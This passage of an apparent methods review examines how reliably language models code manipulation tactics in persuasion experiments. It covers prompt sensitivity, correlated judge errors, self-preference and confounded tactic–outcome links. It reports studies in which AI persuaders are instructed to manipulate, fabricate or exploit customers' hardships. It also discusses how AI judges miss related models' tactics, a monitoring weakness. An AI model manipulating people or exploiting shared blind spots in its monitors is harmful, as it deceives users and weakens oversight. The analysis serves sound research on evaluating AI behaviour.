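Labels can change between two runs of the same prompt, so a test of wording needs to measure how often identical runs disagree. If identical runs disagree on 3% of messages and two different prompts disagree on 4%, the wording probably had little effect. He and colleagues turned off random sampling to make the labels repeatable, so the 21.2% came from the order of the entries, which shows that even repeatable labels can depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

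A new version of the model can also change the labels, even if the prompt stays the same. Companies update and withdraw the models they host, so a team may switch models between experiments without realising it. Teams can avoid this by storing an open model on their own computers. Otherwise, they can recode a fixed set of old transcripts before each new study and compare the new labels with the old ones.

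DeepMind's validation gives a rough idea of how large such changes can be. The challenge set of Akbulut and colleagues contained only messages that an earlier version of their coder had marked. They don't report how many marks survived the update, but the published accuracy and precision allow an upper limit:

share still marked ≤ accuracy / precision = 0.573 / 0.699 = 82%

The limit follows because the share of correct marks (precision times the share marked) can't exceed the total share of correct labels. If the figures are pooled over all eight tactics, the updated coder removed at least 18% of the earlier marks. Some of these would also have disappeared if the old version had been run again, since borderline messages are the most likely to change. The update may have involved a new prompt, a new model or both, so the 18% can't be attributed to any one of these causes.

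### How often a study's conclusion changes

*Large Language Model Hacking* is the largest test of whether such choices alter findings, covering 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets. The researchers labelled the texts with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in the other", first with human labels and then with the models' labels.

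The models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o's labels showed a statistically significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences the human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%.

These figures make the labels look a little worse than they are, because a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a changed conclusion. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold and rarer for large effects. A modest rewording is unlikely to remove DeepMind's gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, but it could easily remove a difference of two or three points. On the other hand, the researchers excluded texts on which the human coders disagreed, and persuasion transcripts contain many such messages.

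A researcher who chose the model and prompt to get a particular result could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. They could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3%. With only the seven best models to choose from, they could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases.

These figures come from varying the model as well as the prompt, so they can't be attributed to the prompts alone. In the researchers' analysis of what predicts a wrong conclusion, the prompt's level of detail and use of examples accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, and the analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation. This suggests that polishing a prompt does little to protect a study from wrong conclusions. But the prompts for each task were all meant to measure the same concept, and about a third were simple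 paraphrases, so the result doesn't show that changing a definition is harmless.

### Guarding against selective choice of prompts

Even honest researchers can end up choosing the prompt that gives the result they expected. Suppose a team expects its new persuader to be more manipulative but finds no difference with its first prompt. The team reads some transcripts, decides that the definition of guilt was too strict, and loosens it. It finds a difference with the second prompt and stops there. If the first prompt had given the expected result, the team wouldn't have looked for a flaw in it. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of producing a false difference, trying ten would give about a 40% chance of at least one. Prompts applied to the same transcripts tend to make similar errors, which lowers that figure, but the chance for each prompt may be well above 5%.

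The simplest safeguard is to fix the prompt before seeing any results. *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends registering the models, prompts and settings in advance and reporting every combination tried. But a first prompt may be bad, like the bargaining prompt that found only half of what the assistants found. Researchers can improve the prompt on pilot conversations, freeze it, and then measure its accuracy on conversations not used to develop it. They should also hide which persuader wrote each pilot message, so that they can't favour wording that separates the persuaders.

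Letting a model revise the prompt is risky unless researchers check the new version against human labels on separate data. When Asgari and colleagues had a Claude model review a handwritten checklist for gaps and ambiguities, it added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Human labels can catch this kind of drift if the researchers look at missed cases and false marks separately.

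Reporting results from several prompts shows readers how much the results depend on the wording. If the prompts are paraphrases of one definition, a study can report the rate and the difference between persuaders for each prompt, along with the range across prompts. If the definitions differ in meaning, each result needs its own name. Averaging the 75% and 25% from the fear example would give 50%, which is not the rate under either definition.

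Researchers can also try to make the coder less sensitive to the wording and order of the scoring guide. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method called RULERS, which translates the guide into a fixed specification and adjusts the scores afterwards. Its results stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the guide. However, stability alone is weak evidence that a coder is good, because a coder that did not use the guide at all would also be stable. A useful further test would be to change the guide's meaning and check whether the scores change.

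Publishing the full prompt takes almost no effort and lets other researchers try their own wording on the same transcripts. Researchers should also publish the examples, the order of the codes, the cut-offs, and the exact model version and settings, because the prompt may not reproduce the labels without them.

### Are human coders any different?

Human coders also respond to their instructions, so these experiments may hold models to a standard that people don't meet. When Baranski and colleagues had new assistants recode old experiments, statistical significance matched the original human coding in 9 of 12 tests, and one relationship changed direction. Significance under the models' labels matched the new assistants' results in 10 of 12. The recoding involved new people as well as new instructions, so the instructions may not have caused the differences. He and colleagues didn't give human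 coders the reordered codebook, so it is unclear whether 21.2% is unusually high.

Human coders have an advantage when the instructions are unclear, because they can ask. A student assistant who doesn't know whether a strike counts as a protest will usually ask, while a model will return a plausible label without flagging the problem. This advantage can be lost, though, because researchers often settle such questions in conversation and never add the answers to the codebook, as *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) points out.

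The greater difference is that coding is easier to repeat with a model than with human coders. Few teams could afford to have student assistants try ten versions of the instructions and then keep the version the team liked, but a team using a model could do this in a few days. Testing other prompts is just as easy, so it is reasonable to expect studies that use model coders to report how their results change with the prompt.

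## Tests of whether model coders share the persuaders' blind spots

Trying several prompts won't reveal a tactic that the coder overlooks under every wording. The risk of such omissions seems greatest when the coder resembles the persuader. Language models learn from much of the same text, and companies then train them in similar ways. One model may therefore treat another's usual phrasing as normal and accept falsehoods that the other repeats. If so, coders would tend to miss the tactics that persuaders use most readily. A study could then report little manipulation because the persuader and coder share a blind spot.

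Each step of this argument could fail. Similar training data may not lead to similar mistakes, and models that make the same mistakes on exams may still detect each other's guilt appeals. A coder could miss a persuader's tactics in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

| Mechanism | Example | Would a coder from another company help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared false beliefs | The persuader repeats a common misconception and the coder accepts it | Only if its training left it without the same misconception |
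| Preference for similar text | The coder excuses pressure phrased the way it would phrase it | Probably |
| Shared norms about influence | Flattery passes as good manners | Only if that company trains for different norms |
| Being swayed by the text | The message convinces the coder that it is harmless | Probably not much |

### Shared false beliefs

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement would occur among people too, because some wrong answers are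 more tempting than others.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A coder that checks a persuader's claims from memory will likewise miss the errors it shares with the persuader.

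Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge written answers to exam questions without an answer key. To measure how similar two models are, they used a variant of kappa that sets chance agreement at the level two independent models with the same accuracies would reach.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

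In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. If this also holds for coding tactics, a better coder will miss fewer tactics, but a larger proportion of those it misses will be ones that other good models also miss. The evidence is correlational and comes from exam questions, so applying it to tactics is a guess.

Models' errors can be correlated for reasons other than a shared blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback as possible causes. But a forecasting error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors of forecasters with nothing else in common would still be correlated.

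In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o used web search to check claims made by GPT-4o persuaders. The search gave it evidence beyond its training data, which should help it catch factual errors it shares with the persuaders. Search doesn't help it extract the claims, however, and GPT-4o might treat a doubtful assumption as background and never list it as a claim. Its claim counts correlate with those of professional fact-checkers, but this is only a partial safeguard.

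The results also contain some evidence against strong leniency toward related models. The checker rated only 62% of claims accurate for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, a close relation, when that model had the information prompt. In the study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caught GPT-5's repeated error about Mount Everest. These cases show that a coder can catch a related model's mistakes, but they don't show how many it misses.

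### Preference for similar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than the output deserves. Most tests ask a model which of two answers is better, which is quite different from coding tactics. The closest match to a codebook is the work of Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where 12 models judged whether outputs met individual yes-or-no criteria. For outputs that failed a criterion, the researchers calculated:

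self-preference ratio = how often the judge wrongly passes its own output / how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' output

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Following instructions | Writing code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
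| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

A program could check the first two kinds of criteria, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a test. The ratios for medical advice are less certain because the standard was a majority vote of five models.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but 97% of its verdicts on code were correct, so it wrongly passed few outputs of any kind. Pombal and colleagues found that the ratio stayed high (between 7 and 15) in most groups of code of similar difficulty.

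The most likely explanation, though speculative, is that a model that overlooks a bug while writing code will also overlook it while checking the code. That would be a shared blind spot rather than a preference for its own style. A missing comma doesn't involve that kind of misunderstanding, and the ratios for following instructions were much closer to 1, with a clear effect for only two of the 12 judges.

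On medical advice, self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe faults than for criteria that describe merits, and stronger for communication than for accuracy. This matters for codebooks because nearly all manipulation codes describe faults in how the persuader communicates. A lenient coder would miss tactics, so self-preference would lower recall.

Hiding the persuader's name from the coder is sensible but may not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of a writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source, but labels naming a source,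 whether true or false, brought a bias back. The two results are consistent if judges respond to stylistic features when the text has them, and persuasion transcripts have many.

Other studies find little or no self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' ratings with human ratings and found no significant preference for a judge's own model family in any of the three tested. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by about 4 and 3 percentage points respectively, while a Qwen judge was about 3 points harsher on its own family. Self-preference therefore varies too much between models and tasks for researchers to correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

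### Shared norms and persuasive text

Companies train chatbots to be warm and agreeable, so one used as a coder might see flattery or emotional closeness as ordinary politeness. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. It gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to elicit six undesirable behaviours, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o label all the replies. Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies.

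The three coders didn't apply one common norm. Claude marked 49% of replies to the relevant prompts as fostering a sense of friendship with the user, compared with 73% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. For sycophancy, where a chatbot distorts the truth to suit the user's views, Claude found 43% of the cases that people had marked, Gemini found 35%, and GPT-4o found 87%. Training on human approval can encourage sycophancy, so the misses by Claude and Gemini would be expected if model coders share the persuaders' norms. GPT-4o's result shows that a model coder needn't miss most cases. All three models date from 2024, and their successors may code these tactics differently.

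*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive language in a text can lead models to give it a higher score than it deserves.

### Why extra coders help less than expected

The usual remedy is to add coders from other companies. If two coders each miss a share *m* of the cases, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

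If two coders each miss 20% of guilt appeals, they will miss 4% in common if their errors are independent, but 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, the second coder catches only 40% of the appeals the first one missed, instead of 80%.

The rule for combining labels matters as well. Suppose each coder also falsely marks 5% of clean messages.

| Rule for marking a tactic | Missed, independent | Missed, correlation 0.5 | False marks, independent | False marks, correlation 0.5 |
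|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 4% | 12% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Both of two | 36% | 28% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| All of three | 49% | 34% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

Requiring three independent coders to agree almost eliminates false labels, but recall falls from 80% to 51% (0.8³). If the coders' errors are correlated, this rule loses fewer real cases but also removes fewer false labels. The last row assumes that the three coders give identical labels on a random half of the messages and err independently on the rest. On that assumption, a hundred coders would still miss 10% of cases, even if a single coder's label were enough to count a tactic as present.

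Measured correlations between judges are often this high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

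The result is 1.4 for three judges with a correlation of 0.56. On a second dataset, which covered the safety of responses, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote of the three judges was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

Errors in the reference labels could explain part of this, because accurate judges all appear wrong when a label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges that disagreed with 8% of the labels would have an error correlation of about 0.43 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation, but they tested five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt. Those models made far more mistakes, so a few bad labels affect the correlation less.

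*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more reliable standard, the majority label of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Researchers who treat a unanimous label as settled would be overconfident, at least on texts that people also find hard to classify.

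Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a leading model and a small open one had an average error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on the first dataset, less often than the three leading models from different companies (93.3%). A small model's disagreement may be more useful for choosing which messages people should read than as a vote.

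Extra models can't replace human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can more than halve the number of human labels needed.

### Crossing persuaders with coders

Researchers need persuaders and coders from several model families each, plus human labels for every persuader's messages, to isolate a shared blind spot. For example, people might identify the guilt appeals written by persuaders from companies A and B, and the control coders would then come from companies with no persuader in the study.

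| | Finds in A's messages | Finds in B's messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder from A | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
| Control coders | 70% | 80% | −10 points |

Of coder A's 20-point shortfall, 10 points arise because A's guilt appeals are harder for all the coders to spot. The other 10 are the own-family effect. Without the control coders, a researcher would attribute all 20 points to the family relationship. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work on the same problem, in which simple comparisons mix a judge's bias with real differences in quality.

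Comparing coders and persuaders across model families won't reveal a blind spot that every model has, since all the coders would miss the same messages. Only human labels can reveal it, so people must also read messages that no model marked. Including human persuaders would help too. If coders find 80% of the guilt appeals that people write but only 60% of equally clear ones written by AI, the AI's writing style probably makes them harder to detect.

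The design requires a lot of human reading. Measuring the own-family effect to within about 10 points would take roughly 300 confirmed guilt appeals per persuader. If 9% of messages contain one, people would have to read more than 3,000 messages per persuader to find that many. Telling the persuaders to use guilt would reduce the reading, but might make the appeals more obvious than the ones that worry researchers.

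Existing studies cover parts of this test. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses the right calculation, but applies it to choices between responses rather than to tactic labels. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and related model, which indicates self-preference.

*DarkBench* is closer in subject matter. Its coders came from three model families, and the 14 models whose replies they coded include members of all three. Its published rates let readers compare how each coder coded its own family with how the other two coded that family. The figures below are averages across all six behaviours.

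| Coder | Own family's rate minus other models' rate | Same difference according to the other two coders | Own-family effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −17 points | −20 points | +3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +3 points | +4 points | −1 point |
| GPT-4o | +7 points | +5 points | +2 points |

A negative effect would mean that a coder was lenient toward its own family, and there is hardly any sign of this. The result for Claude depends on the scale, because Claude marked fewer replies overall. Ratios would suggest slight leniency, since Claude marked its own family 54% as often as other models, while the other two coders marked that family 60% and 62% as often. Kran and colleagues point to one possible case of bias, in which Gemini rated its own family as less prone to promoting its maker's products. That effect is about 6 points by the calculation in the table.

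This is mildly reassuring about differences between families, but it compares coders only with each other. The 1,680 human labels cover 120 replies from each of the 14 models, enough for a rough comparison with human coders, but the main agreement figures pool all the models. The replies were also single answers to leading prompts, not attempts to change someone's mind.

The transcripts from Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment suit a test of shared blind spots, because models from five families acted as persuaders and GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro coded the conversations. But humans labelled only 75 book descriptions, or about 15 per persuader family if they were evenly spread, and the published agreement scores pool the families.

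Requiring all three coders to agree could itself bias comparisons between persuaders, because one coder that misses a tactic used by its own model family is enough to block the label. The GPT, Claude and Gemini persuaders each had a coder from their own family, while the DeepSeek and Qwen persuaders did not. If each coder found 80% of the tactics used by unrelated persuaders and 60% of those used by its own family, with independent errors, the panel would find 51% of DeepSeek's tactics (0.8³) but only 38% of GPT's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6). DeepSeek would then look more manipulative even if the two behaved identically. With a majority vote, the figures would be 90% and 83%. The comparison between sponsored and other books is safer, because the same persuader described both.

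### Why a coder may notice what a persuader does

Recognising a tactic may be much easier than avoiding it. A coder only has to answer a narrow question about a message, whereas a persuader has to write the whole message in pursuit of a goal. A model that uses guilt because its instructions call for it may still label the tactic correctly when given a codebook that includes guilt.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had fifteen models advise simulated customers who mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money. In some conditions, hidden instructions from the company told the model to promote the option it would not otherwise recommend. Nine open models, including three from the Qwen family, pushed that option in 54.1% of replies with a plain instruction and 13.9% without one. A Qwen model and a Llama model then judged whether each reply used the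 customer's difficulty as leverage. On replies where the two judges agreed with each other and two human annotators also agreed with each other, the judges' labels matched the human ones with a kappa of 0.89. This suggests that a model can help to identify exploitation of customers even if other models in its family exploit them when instructed.

The coder may also have information that makes the task easier. Jiang and colleagues told these judges which option the company wanted to promote. Other models, which saw only the conversation, averaged at most 62% accuracy at spotting exploitative replies, on test sets where guessing would give 50%. The gap overstates the value of knowing the goal, since the second group included smaller models and the kappa of 0.89 leaves out replies that people or judges disagreed about. Still, it suggests that researchers should tell coders the persuader's goal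 when the code depends on it. They should also check whether coders then wrongly flag more clean messages, because a coder that expects manipulation may find it in harmless advice.

Facts help in the same way, as the catalogue entries did in the bookshop experiment. But no document can show whether a gentle question is a guilt appeal, so for codes like that the coder has to rely on its own sense of what is normal.

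The case for trusting model coders related to the persuader is therefore strongest for false claims that can be checked against a source and for tactics the persuader was told to use. It is weakest for pressure the persuader applies without instructions, because that pressure comes from the model's ordinary habits, and a coder with similar habits may treat it as acceptable. A team that can collect only a few hundred human labels should use many of them on messages from uninstructed persuaders that no model coder marked.

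## Studies that relate coded tactics to attitude change

Most persuasion experiments aren't designed to show which tactics work, because researchers randomise who talks to a persuader but let the persuader choose its own tactics. A link between a tactic and attitude change can therefore have several causes, and errors in the labels can weaken the link or create a false one. Studies differ in how much they randomise. Some only observe the tactics, others randomly vary the persuader's instructions, and one limited how much the persuader could write.

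### Tactics that the persuader chose

The largest reported association is between appeals to guilt and fewer donations. In the donation chats that Petrova and colleagues coded, 32.7% of people donated when the main model coder, Qwen3, had marked an appeal to guilt, compared with 56.0% when it hadn't. Guilt was the only one of the 22 strategies tested that was associated with significantly fewer donations. The persuaders were human, so the result might differ for an AI that appeals to guilt more or less skilfully.

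Petrova and colleagues suggest that guilt makes people feel pushed, so they push back. But persuaders may also turn to guilt because the other person is already refusing. The timing of the first guilt appeal fits this second explanation rather well:

| First guilt appeal | Conversations | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 913 | 56.0% |
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |

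Persuaders have little reason to appeal to guilt once their partner has agreed to donate, so late guilt appeals will mostly occur in conversations where the partner hasn't yet agreed. Early appeals are less affected by this, but their 10-point gap isn't statistically significant. With only 37 conversations, the true gap could be anywhere from about 26 points fewer donations to 6 points more.

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose 500 participants are open to persuasion and shift their attitudes by 12 points, while 500 are resistant and shift by 2. The persuader appeals to guilt with 10% of the open participants and 40% of the resistant ones. Suppose also that guilt has no effect on anyone.

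| | Open participants | Resistant participants | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt appeal | 50 | 200 | 4 points |
| No guilt appeal | 450 | 300 | 8 points |

Guilt appeals appear to halve the persuader's success. Even if each appeal really moved people 2 points further, conversations with guilt appeals would average 6 points, still less than the rest.

Researchers can adjust for attitudes measured before the conversation, but resistance often shows only once people start talking. Petrova and colleagues therefore adjusted for how positive and how interested the other person's replies were, averaged over the whole conversation. Before any adjustment, the odds of donating were 0.38 times as high with a guilt appeal as without one. In the adjusted model, which also included reciprocity, they were 0.60 times as high. The change is hard to interpret because the averages don't show whether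 people became negative before or after the guilt appeal. If they were negative before it, the adjustment removes some of the bias, but if guilt made them negative, it removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

A tactic can look more effective than it is if persuaders use it after the other person has agreed to donate. Offers of reciprocity were associated with more donations (72.2% versus 52.2%), but in the paper's example from a successful chat, the persuader says "That's great! Every bit helps" before offering to match the donation, apparently in response to a decision already made.

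Akbulut and colleagues looked for links between tactics and belief change in DeepMind's conversations about public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were negatively associated with belief change, while othering (setting people against a group) and making people doubt their environment were positively associated with it. These results come from the latest version of the paper because an earlier version contained a data error.

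The associations between cues and outcomes should be treated as leads to follow up. The team compared eight cues with four outcomes and didn't correct for the number of tests. If no cue were related to any outcome, 32 tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce one or two significant results on average. Differences between topics could also produce an association. For example, if people are easier to persuade about public broadcasting, where doubts about the media come up naturally, then making people doubt their environment will look effective in any analysis that pools the topics.

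Both studies found a negative association for guilt, one with human fundraisers and the other with an AI discussing policy, which makes a fluke less likely. But if both kinds of persuader turn to guilt when they meet resistance, the studies would show this association even if guilt did no harm.

In the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most associated with the persuader winning the participant over. The agreement may have prompted the flattery, because "great reasoning!" is a natural thing to write once somebody starts to agree. The association could also come from differences between persuaders. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaders gave more compliments than the human ones and succeeded more often (83% against 65%), so a comparison that mixed the two would make flattery look useful even if the AI won people over entirely with its explanations.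 A fair test has to compare conversations with the same persuader about the same questions, and preferably count only the compliments given before the participant began to change their mind.

A difference in statistical significance between two tactics can also mislead. In the 32 conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed, only appeals to authority had a significant negative association with belief change (−0.097, p = 0.048), but the estimate for reasoning was nearly as large (−0.091, p = 0.112). The data are therefore almost no evidence that authority is a worse tactic than reasoning.

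### How label errors change the result

If a coder makes mistakes at random, some of the conversations it marks will lack the tactic, and some it leaves unmarked will contain it. This makes the two groups more alike, so the measured difference in attitude change between them shrinks.

The size of the shrinkage follows from two figures. One is precision. The other is negative predictive value, the share of unmarked conversations that really don't contain the tactic. Suppose a tactic changes attitudes by *d* points. The marked group gets the benefit of *d* in a share of its conversations equal to the precision. The unmarked group gets it in a share equal to 1 minus the negative predictive value. Subtracting one from the other gives:

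measured difference = (precision + negative predictive value − 1) × *d*

With a precision of 0.70 and a negative predictive value of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.65, so a true difference of 4 points is measured as 2.6. A study would need about 2.4 times as many participants (1/0.65²) to detect the smaller difference as reliably. In the first example, where a model and a person coded 1,000 messages, precision was 50% and the negative predictive value was 97%. Coding with that accuracy would shrink any measured effect by more than half, even though the model and the person agreed 95% of the time.

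Tactics that the coder recognises well will also look more powerful than those it recognises badly. Even if blunt flattery and subtle appeals to guilt had identical effects, a study could easily detect only the effect of flattery.

All of this assumes that the coder's errors are unrelated to the conversation's outcome, which the donation chats give some reason to doubt. Qwen3 marked guilt in 104 conversations, while the other two models marked it in 35 and 36. All three agreed on 16. If Qwen3's extra marks were mostly random errors, those conversations should have ended in donations about as often as the rest, around 56% of the time. In the 63 conversations that only Qwen3 marked, 30.2% of people donated, compared with 37.5% in the 16 that all three models marked, a difference that could be chance.

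Petrova and colleagues conclude that even borderline guilt appeals are associated with fewer donations. Qwen3 may well have been right about guilt appeals that the other models missed. But the models' input also included up to five earlier turns, which would often have contained a refusal. "Don't you want to help these children?" sounds more like a guilt appeal after "No, I need the money" than after "Tell me more". A model that treats resistance as a sign of a guilt appeal will find guilt appeals in conversations that end without a donation. Replicating the result with three models only partly guards against this bias, because all three received the same earlier turns.

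A coder that can see that participants were persuaded may make the opposite error and mark tactics too readily in those conversations. Suppose 500 participants are persuaded and 500 are not, and a tactic with no effect appears in 100 conversations of each kind. The coder finds the tactic in all 200. Among the conversations without the tactic, it also falsely marks 5% of those where participants were not persuaded and 15% of those where they were.

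| | Gave way | Held out | Share who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder marks the tactic | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| Coder doesn't mark it | 340 | 380 | 47% |

The tactic now seems to raise the persuader's success rate by 10 points. Collecting more conversations would only make this false result look more certain.

Studies differ in how easily the outcome could influence the coder's labels. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, GPT-5.5 labelled whole conversations, including what the participant did, so signs that the participant had been persuaded could affect whether it labelled the advisor's messages as flattery. In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o extracted claims from one persuader message at a time, so the participant's reply couldn't influence the count. Researchers with whole-conversation labels can check for this influence by coding the transcripts again without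 the participant's turns. If a tactic's association with success mostly disappears, the original labels may have reflected the outcome, although removing those turns also removes some context the coder needed.

### Instructions assigned at random

Randomly assigning the persuader's instructions removes the worst part of the first problem, because resistant people are then equally common under every instruction. The persuader can still push harder on resistant people.

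Hackenburg and colleagues gave their persuaders one of eight prompts. The information prompt moved people by 10.6 points compared with the control group, and a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Two prompts based on well-known theories did worse than the basic one. One, moral reframing, ties the issue to the listener's own values, and the other, deep canvassing, begins by drawing out the listener's views.

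To connect these results with what the persuaders wrote, the team calculated the average number of checkable claims and the average final attitude under each prompt, then fitted a line through these averages. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). An interested participant may keep the conversation going, hear more claims and be easier to persuade, which could bias a comparison of individuals. Comparing averages reduces this bias because random assignment spreads such people evenly over the prompts.

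The prompts changed more about the persuader's behavior than the number of claims it made, so the slope of 0.30 still isn't the effect of adding one claim to a conversation. A persuader that spends its first few turns asking about someone's views makes fewer claims and also argues less, and either could explain why it persuades less. The slope would measure the effect of a claim only if the prompts affected attitudes purely through the number of claims.

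Other results from the same study suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain the gains in persuasion. The team also trained a model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had some persuaders send the top-rated one. For the open models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points. For the commercial models in the third experiment, it added 0.32 claims and 0.80 points, and the claims would account for about 0.1 points. Either each claim had a much larger effect in these conversations, or most of the gain came from something the claim count doesn't measure, such as which claims the persuader chose or how well it explained them.

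The slope also depends on how the extractor counts claims. If GPT-4o found exactly half of the claims in every message, each counted claim would represent two actual claims, and the slope per actual claim would be 0.15.

Across all the randomised conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among models that companies had already trained for conversation. They first predicted each condition's average number of claims from the model, prompt and training. They then compared how well this prediction accounted for attitudes with the best prediction they could make directly from the conditions. The 44% therefore includes any effect of other things that varied with the number of claims, such as message length. The result is good evidence that persuaders who use more facts tend to be more persuasive, but weaker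 evidence that the facts cause the persuasion.

#### Does inventing facts help?

Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points and changed persuasion by −0.73 points (p = 0.157). They take this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of trying to be persuasive and don't themselves increase persuasion.

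However, the experiment was a very weak test of the effect of false claims. In a conversation with 20 claims, an increase of 2.5 percentage points is only half a false claim. So small a change would be unlikely to move attitudes much, whatever effect false claims have. The result does suggest that the instruction itself did little to help the persuader, since the margin of error allows for a gain of only about 0.3 points.

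The team also compared the conditions within each experiment. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive. This comparison covers a much wider range of false claims, but the conditions that differed in accuracy also differed in the model and its training, so the result is only a little better than an observational one.

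#### Steering towards manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues randomised an instruction to manipulate, which is closer to randomising the tactics themselves. On public policy, the instruction produced far more manipulative cues but no significant difference in beliefs or behaviour.

This counts against the idea that the cues are powerful as a group, but it doesn't show that each one is ineffective. If fear and guilt reduce persuasion while othering increases it, as the observed associations tentatively suggest, a persuader that uses more of all the cues could be no more persuasive overall. A persuader that focuses on guilt and urgency may also leave out good arguments it would otherwise have made.

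In the other two domains, steering did make some difference. When the persuader had instructions to manipulate, participants discussing investments more often strengthened their existing belief, and those discussing food supplements more often switched sides. The team ran the model coder only on the policy conversations, because they had validated it only there, so the two domains where the instructions had an effect have no tactic labels. An obvious next step would be to code those transcripts after a fresh check against human labels.

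### Mediation in the shopping study

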